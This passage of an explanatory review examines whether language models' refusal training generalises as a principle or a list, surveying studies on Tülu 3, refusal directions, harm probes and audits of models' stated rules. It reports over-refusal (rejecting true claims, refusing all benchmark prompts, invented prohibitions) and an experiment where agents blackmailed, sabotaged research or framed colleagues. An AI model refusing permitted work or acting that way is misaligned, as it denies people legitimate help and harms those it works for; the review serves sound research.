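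*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this worry in Tülu 3, an open model whose developer, Ai2, published all of its training data. Of about 940,000 training examples, roughly 250 teach the model to correct false claims about inventors in questions such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject true claims as well. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it denied that he had. These are rebuttals rather than refusals, but a substitution audit would test them in the same way. The model still rebutted the claim when a new inventor was swapped in, which would look like good generalisation to anyone who tested only false claims.

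The researchers then retrained the model with different amounts of this data. Removing the false-claim examples reduced the error, and so did adding examples in which the claim was true and the model answered. Every version still rejected more than 90 percent of the false claims. The added examples had the same effect as the boundary pairs for political requests, and they did not visibly weaken the model's rejection of false claims.

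The same data also includes 220 prompts that teach Tülu 3 who made it. The model sometimes told users that Ai2 had made other companies' models too. A few hundred examples out of nearly a million can evidently affect, for better or worse, how a model treats entities that none of them mention.

How well refusal training generalizes may depend on whether the model already represents the cases similarly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes training models to refuse questions that they would otherwise get wrong. A Llama model trained on questions where it recalled nothing about the subject refused 82 percent of new questions of that kind. When it was trained on questions where it recalled something about the subject but still answered wrongly, it refused only 33 percent of new ones. The paper attributes the difference to the model's internal states, which share a common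 pattern in the first group and vary from subject to subject in the second. By the same reasoning, a refusal might generalize easily between two nationalities but poorly between two pathogens that the model represents very differently, though none of these studies tested that.

### Recovering a known list of topics

Tülu 3 also lets auditors check their methods against a known answer. Its safety data covers 36 topics that the model should refuse or handle specially, from privacy violations to users who treat the assistant as a person. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tried to recover these topics from the model's behaviour alone. The program repeatedly got the model to suggest sensitive topics, then tested each one with six requests and counted it as refused if at least half of them failed.

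The program found 30 of the 36 topics according to the article's breakdown, although its abstract says 31. Asking the model to list what it won't discuss found 28. Both methods found all 16 topics that concern harm. Most of the missed topics were matters of style, such as a user sharing a dream or asking for recommendations. The researchers initially missed more of these because they asked the model only what it thought of a topic, which doesn't trigger refusals that depend on how a user phrases a request.

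The success rate for simply asking doesn't carry over to other models. When Rager and colleagues asked a version of DeepSeek-R1 for its forbidden topics, it didn't mention the politically sensitive Chinese subjects that the program later found. They also examined a model that the company Perplexity had retrained to remove this censorship. It answered normally at full precision, so an audit of that version would have missed the refusals in line with Chinese government positions that reappeared when they compressed its weights.

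Measuring refusals outside the training topics would be more useful than recall for telling a list from a principle. A model that had learned only its training topics would refuse little else. Refusing a harmful topic without having seen an example of it is therefore a sign of generalisation, while refusing a harmless one is a sign of overreach. Rager and colleagues didn't score refusals outside the 36 topics, but somebody could do so with Tülu 3's public data.

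### Training on reasons and training on lists

Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, trains a model on feedback from another model that follows written principles. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) compared long lists of principles with a single one, roughly "do what is best for humanity". The largest models generalised from the single principle and became harmless assistants with no stated interest in things like power. Detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms, so Kundu and colleagues saw a use for both.

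In 2024, OpenAI researchers introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall a written safety policy and reason about it. As with constitutional AI, the trained model may use the written principle or may only have learned the pattern of decisions it produced.

Anthropic explicitly argued for giving models reasons in January 2026, when it replaced its list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document explaining how Claude should behave and why. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules" to handle new situations well. *Claude's Constitution* says that it plays a crucial role in training.

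In May, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provided some evidence for this approach. It studied models acting as agents in fictional workplaces, where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations, but misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then generated new responses under instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values. When they trained on these responses with the instructions removed, misconduct fell to about 3 percent. The assistant's final decision was the same in both datasets, and the gap remained when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

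In a third dataset, which looked nothing like the test, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data reduced misconduct to about 1 percent, as low as training on 85 million tokens of the workplace scenarios did. In the last step of building the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped that step, misconduct was 19 percent, only slightly lower than with no training.

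This is good evidence that the content of the answers matters more than the decision they reach. It is weaker evidence that the reasons in the answers matter, because rewriting an answer to fit a constitution can also make it more careful, more thorough and better written. The experiments measured misconduct, so they don't show whether a model trained this way would refuse requests to insult a nationality it hadn't seen in training, or whether it would still answer harmless questions about one. The closest evidence on refusals is in the last row of the *Refuse without Refusal* table. Llama answered 80 percent of safe prompts when trained on explanations that named the requested act, compared with 66 percent when trained on explanations that referred only to "such a request".

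Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results when they tested rules that the fine-tuning examples didn't illustrate. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, they invented a charter for assigning crews to trading ships and trained some models on a large body of documents about it. They then fine-tuned all of them on worked decisions that illustrated five of the charter's seven clauses. The models followed those five almost perfectly, whether or not they had been trained on the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53 percent of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 19 percent if it hadn't. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent.

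The documents therefore helped, but both models often failed to apply rules they had only read about. Much of the gain came from documents that showed the two clauses being applied, since replacing these with general descriptions shrank it. In a second setting, an invented programming language, fine-tuning on some of the rules made the models follow the others less.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model still follows a principle when some training examples contradict it. They trained GLM on the charter documents and on 8,192 decisions where following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Changing 164 of the training decisions (2 percent) to favour profit cut that to 13 percent, although the model could still recite and endorse the charter in conversation. This may be the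 most practically important result of the group, because refusal data assembled from several sources could easily contain 2 percent of examples that contradict the stated policy. The task was artificial, though, and most conditions had only one training run.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) compared training a model on rules with reasons and on rules alone. They trained three copies of a 20-billion-parameter open model, each on a different version of a constitution with the same five rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. One version gave no reasons, another said that the constitution assigned the rules, and the third derived the other rules from loyalty to the United States. After further training that rewarded breaking the rules, all three models were about equally harmful, and none consistently did better on the other tests. They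 cite a 2026 study by Li, Wichers and colleagues in which explaining the values behind rules did make a model less likely to reinterpret them.

The null result may be partly due to the reason given in the third constitution, which says to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That reason doesn't help a model recognise which unfamiliar requests are harmful, but an explanation of how insults or dangerous chemicals hurt people might. There was also only one training run per constitution, so small benefits could have gone unnoticed.

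*Self-CTRL* (2026) trained models on 756 requests from eight of ten categories of behaviour, rewarding them when the principles they reported agreed with how they responded. Agreement also improved in the two categories left out of training. But the measure doesn't require good principles. As the article points out, a model that says it refuses everything, and does, is perfectly consistent.

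## Evidence from inside the model and from its stated rules

Two models can respond identically to every pair in an audit while relying on different features of the requests, such as the harm an insult would do or the phrase "write an insulting". Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to measure which feature it uses. Anyone can ask the model what rule it follows, though the model Baines and colleagues trained could recite its charter while breaking it.

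### Directions and probes

Researchers treat each hidden state as a point in a space with one dimension for every number in the state, which they call activation space. A *direction* in this space is a fixed pattern of change across the numbers. The usual way to find one is to average the states for two groups of requests and subtract:

v = (average state for harmful requests) − (average state for harmless requests)

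A request's score is how far its state h(x) lies along v:

s(x) = h(x) · v / |v|

If each state had only two numbers, with harmful requests averaging (5, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1), v would be (4, 0) and the score would be the state's first number. Cosine similarity measures how alike two directions are. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as harmful or harmless, from the model's hidden state. An accurate probe shows that the state contains information related to the label, but the model's refusals may not depend on that information. To test whether they do, researchers change the state and see whether the response changes.

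### Many kinds of refusal, one effect

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction mediates refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2026) complicated this finding. It calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of hate speech, of questions too vague to answer and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

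But adding any of the 11 directions to the hidden states had much the same effect in all three models tested, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The directions differed mainly in the reasons the models gave for refusing, such as the request being illegal or the model not being human. This similarity is partly a ceiling effect, because the models usually refused nearly everything at the strengths used in the main comparison. The directions were easier to tell apart at moderate strengths.

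The researchers also tested whether the directions follow the topic of a request or the reason for refusing it. They had a language model rewrite the 32 prompts used to calculate a direction, keeping the topic but calling for another kind of refusal, and then recalculated the direction. When they turned safety prompts into requests for things a model can't do, adding the new direction raised the number of refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Directions from three rewrites that called for safety refusals raised the number of those refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, and directions from two other rewrites had no measurable effect.

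The researchers conclude that the directions mainly track the reason. Only the first result is large, though, and the "before" figures come from the model with no direction added, so they don't show how much the rewriting contributed. The prompts' subject matter supports the conclusion better. Politics and law, for example, appeared in all 11 kinds, so topic alone is unlikely to explain the differences between directions.

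*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also finds separate directions for refusals due to ignorance and refusals due to danger. When a model refuses a request about an obscure pathogen, an auditor could use these directions to check why, since a refusal for lack of information would be a false pass.

None of this shows that the model uses a principle to select which requests to refuse. A shared direction shows only that many different inputs lead to a common refusal state. Those inputs could still be entries on a trigger list, just as alarming words share a direction. To distinguish a list from a principle, researchers have to look at the earlier step where the model separates the requests it will refuse from the rest.

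### Recognising harm and refusing it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a candidate for that earlier step. They compared the model's hidden state at the last token of the user's request with its state at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that the system adds. States at the first position grouped by whether the request was harmful, and states at the second grouped by whether the model refused. A harmless request that the model wrongly refused therefore resembled other harmless requests at first and other refused requests a few tokens later. In Llama 2, they measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions.

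To check that the two directions do different things, the researchers asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A commenter on their post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers accepted that the refusal direction may be fairly shallow, producing words that mean refusal rather than a decision to decline. The objection doesn't weaken their evidence that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of harm.

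This separation could help show whether an alarming word makes a model misread a harmless request or triggers the refusal more directly, which the synonym swaps could not settle. Misreading is more likely if the harm score rises along with the refusal rate. If the model refuses while the harm score stays low, the word probably triggers the refusal in some other way.

The harm signal also varies by category. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied 11 categories in three models, using 100 matched pairs for each. One pair asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation, growing illegal cannabis in one version and heirloom tomatoes in the other. They calculated a direction v for each category and another, g, from pairs across all categories. They then subtracted the part of v that lies along g:

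category residual = v − (v · ĝ) ĝ

Here ĝ is g scaled to length 1. If v were (3, 4) and ĝ were (1, 0), the residual would be (0, 4).

Adding the residual for hate and violence, or the one for adult content, made all three models much more likely to judge a harmless request harmful. Residuals for several other categories had little effect. The ranking of categories by their effect on these judgements was similar across models (correlations of 0.89 to 0.97), but the ranking by their effect on refusals was less similar (0.59 to 0.80). In Qwen2.5-7B, the hate residual raised the rate of "harmful" judgements by 60.6 percentage points but produced refusals only 1.0 percent of the time. The residual for illegal activity raised that rate by 5.1 points but produced refusals 7.1 percent of the time.

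A model can therefore represent harm in general and still treat categories differently, so the results of an audit of insults may not apply to medicines. However, Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one, which means their harm directions may also contain some refusal.

### Whether a harm signal follows harm

A direction that researchers label "harmfulness" could be a list of triggers. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harm, from racial hate to employment scams. They trained each probe on just 10 harmful prompts, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection as the harmless examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, one shared direction accounted for at least 95 percent of the probes' combined variation at every layer but one. The shared direction looks like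 a single concept of harm, but it may partly represent the difference between Alpaca and everything else.

Other results from the study support that suspicion. Average accuracy was 90 percent on held-out prompts from the same sources and 65 percent on new datasets. The words that scored highest for harm included "say", "top" and "Halifax".

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, in effect ran a substitution audit on probes. Their probes were over 98 percent accurate on data like their training data, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. They had GPT-4o replace the dangerous parts of harmful requests with innocent ones, keeping the grammar. The probes classified only 8 to 37 percent of the new requests as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless requests to change their form, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent, so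 the probes had apparently learned the phrasing typical of harmful datasets.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models themselves understand harm, because the models classified requests with 96.5 to 100 percent accuracy when asked directly. But that test used the original datasets, not the edited requests on which the probes failed, so a model that relied on phrasing could have done just as well. A probe's failure also doesn't show that the model lacks a better harm signal, since a probe trained on a narrow dataset can learn the wrong feature.

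*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) uses a better design for testing generality. The researchers identified weights involved in producing one category of harmful text, excluding prompts that overlapped with a second category. Removing those weights substantially reduced harmful output in the second category too. This is good evidence that the categories share a mechanism, but the mechanism is involved in writing harmful text, not in deciding whether to refuse.

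### A test with held-out entities

Stronger evidence for a learned principle would be a harm signal that predicts refusals for entities missing from the refusal training. Researchers could fine-tune a model to refuse insults about ten nationalities, calculate a harm direction from matched pairs about those ten, and then measure the scores and refusals for other nationalities. A simple way to analyse the results is

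log-odds of refusal = a + b × s(x) + c × n(x)

where s(x) is the harm score and n(x) is 1 for a held-out nationality and 0 for a trained one. A learned principle predicts that b is clearly positive and c is close to zero. The scores must also be high for insults about held-out nationalities and low for harmless questions about them. Without that check, a harm signal that was just a list of the ten names could produce the same values of b and c.

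The combinations of score and response would help to locate a failure:

| Request about a held-out entity | Harm score | Response | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | high | refuses | the harm signal and refusal both generalise |
| Harmful | high | answers | the model recognises the harm, but refusal doesn't depend on it |
| Harmful | low | answers | the model doesn't recognise the harm, or lacks information about the entity |
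| Harmless | high | refuses | the model misreads the request |
| Harmless | low | refuses | refusal responds to something else, such as a word |

The researchers would then have to change the harm score directly and check that refusals change with it, because a score can predict refusals without causing them. They would also need to vary the wording, or the direction might represent the phrase "write an insulting". No published study appears to have run the whole test, although Zhao and colleagues and Park and colleagues have each done parts of it.

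### What models say their rules are

The model's own description of its policy is an easier source of evidence. In April 2026, *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* introduced the Symbolic-Neural Consistency Audit, which compares that description with the model's behaviour. It covers four models and 45 harm categories, with 47,496 observations.

In the audit, each model first answers five questions about a category of requests, including when it refuses, when it complies and whether framing matters. A judge model sorts the answers into absolute rules (always refuse), conditional rules (refuse unless a stated condition holds), adaptive rules (the framing matters too) and answers too vague to test. The models then respond to test requests in separate conversations. The consistency score is the share of scored requests for which the response matches the model's stated rule.

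| Model | Overall consistency | Consistency on absolute rules | Plain harmful requests refused | Rewritten harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.800 | 0.777 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.545 | 0.324 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.294 | 0.264 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.245 | 0.214 | 56% | 19% |

DeepSeek and Llama gave rules of absolute refusal for more than 70 percent of categories. GPT-4.1 mostly gave adaptive rules, and o4-mini gave no testable rule for 13 categories, sometimes because it refused to describe its policy. All four models gave the same type of rule for only 5 of the 45 categories.

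The gap is real, but the overall scores exaggerate it for some models and distort the comparison between them. The audit used 450 plain harmful requests and 9,000 rewritten versions, so most scores mainly measure whether a model still follows its rule when a request is reworded. GPT-4.1's adaptive rules seem to be an exception, because the violation counts add up only if the audit scored those rules on about 10 plain requests per category, compared with about 200 requests for the other rule types. On absolute rules, where the comparison is fairer, GPT-4.1 was only slightly more consistent than DeepSeek.

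The score doesn't penalise blanket refusal much either. The audit found no violations on the sets meant to test over-refusal. This seems inconsistent with its scoring rule, under which a model that claims absolute refusal breaks its rule by answering a harmless request in the same category. Those requests probably didn't count towards the scores. This helps o4-mini, which refused every prompt from *OR-Bench*. The audit describes all 1,974 of those prompts as harmless, but the total equals the benchmark's hard and toxic sets combined, so about a third were probably harmful. Some of o4-mini's refusals also came from Microsoft's filter, which doesn't take the model's stated rules into account.

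The choice of judge is a smaller problem. DeepSeek-V3.1 classified the stated rules, including its own, although the article describes the judge as external to the four models. GPT-4o agreed with 156 of its 180 classifications, and most of the disagreements concerned o4-mini.

A mismatch also doesn't show whether the stated rule or the behaviour is wrong. DeepSeek said it would always refuse requests for religious proselytising, then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. Most people would probably find the post acceptable and the stated rule too strict. Asking a model for its "safety policy" on a subject may lead it to invent a prohibition, and according to the audit itself, its questions could push models towards absolute rules.

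### Why a stated rule may not guide refusals

A model can state a rule just by producing plausible text about safety, which is plentiful in its training data, but to follow the rule it has to recognise that a particular request falls under it and use that recognition in its response. GPT-4 failed in a similar way when it could recognise that two drug names meant the same thing but seldom used that fact until the prompt reminded it to.

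The two abilities may also come from different stages of training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The direction that separates true statements from false ones stayed much the same, while the refusal direction changed. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found a similar contrast in OLMo-3, an open model whose developer publishes checkpoints from throughout training. The model could separate moral from neutral text early in its initial training, but its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the nearest equivalent before assistant training.

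Reblitz-Richardson then tested whether refusal depends on the moral information, using 42 pairs of matched requests that lead the model to opposite moral judgements. For each pair, the experiment copied parts of the model's internal state from one request to the other. The table shows how much of the full effect on each measure came from copying only the main directions that represent moral content.

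| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

The effect on judgement kept growing as more directions were included, but the effect on refusal levelled off. Copying a single harm direction produced 33 percent of the effect on refusal, at least as much as copying all 16 moral directions did. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow signal of harm and only slightly on the model's wider moral knowledge.

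A narrow signal isn't necessarily bad, because a model following a principle about harm needs to detect harm but can ignore whether a request is disloyal or unfair. The 33 percent figure may be more worrying, because it leaves about two thirds of the effect on refusal unexplained, and particular words could account for some of that. The difference between judgement and refusal is also uncertain, since the confidence interval for a closely related comparison includes zero. OLMo-3 refused at most about 17 percent of the requests with harmful intent, so the experiment measured movement along the refusal direction more than actual refusals.

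In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, copying the moral directions produced 85 percent of the effect on refusal and 79 percent of the effect on judgement, so its refusals seem to use much the same information as its moral judgements. Yet the directions for the two decisions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.08. A low similarity therefore doesn't show that a model refuses without using its moral judgement, because both decisions can use the same information and still have separate outputs.
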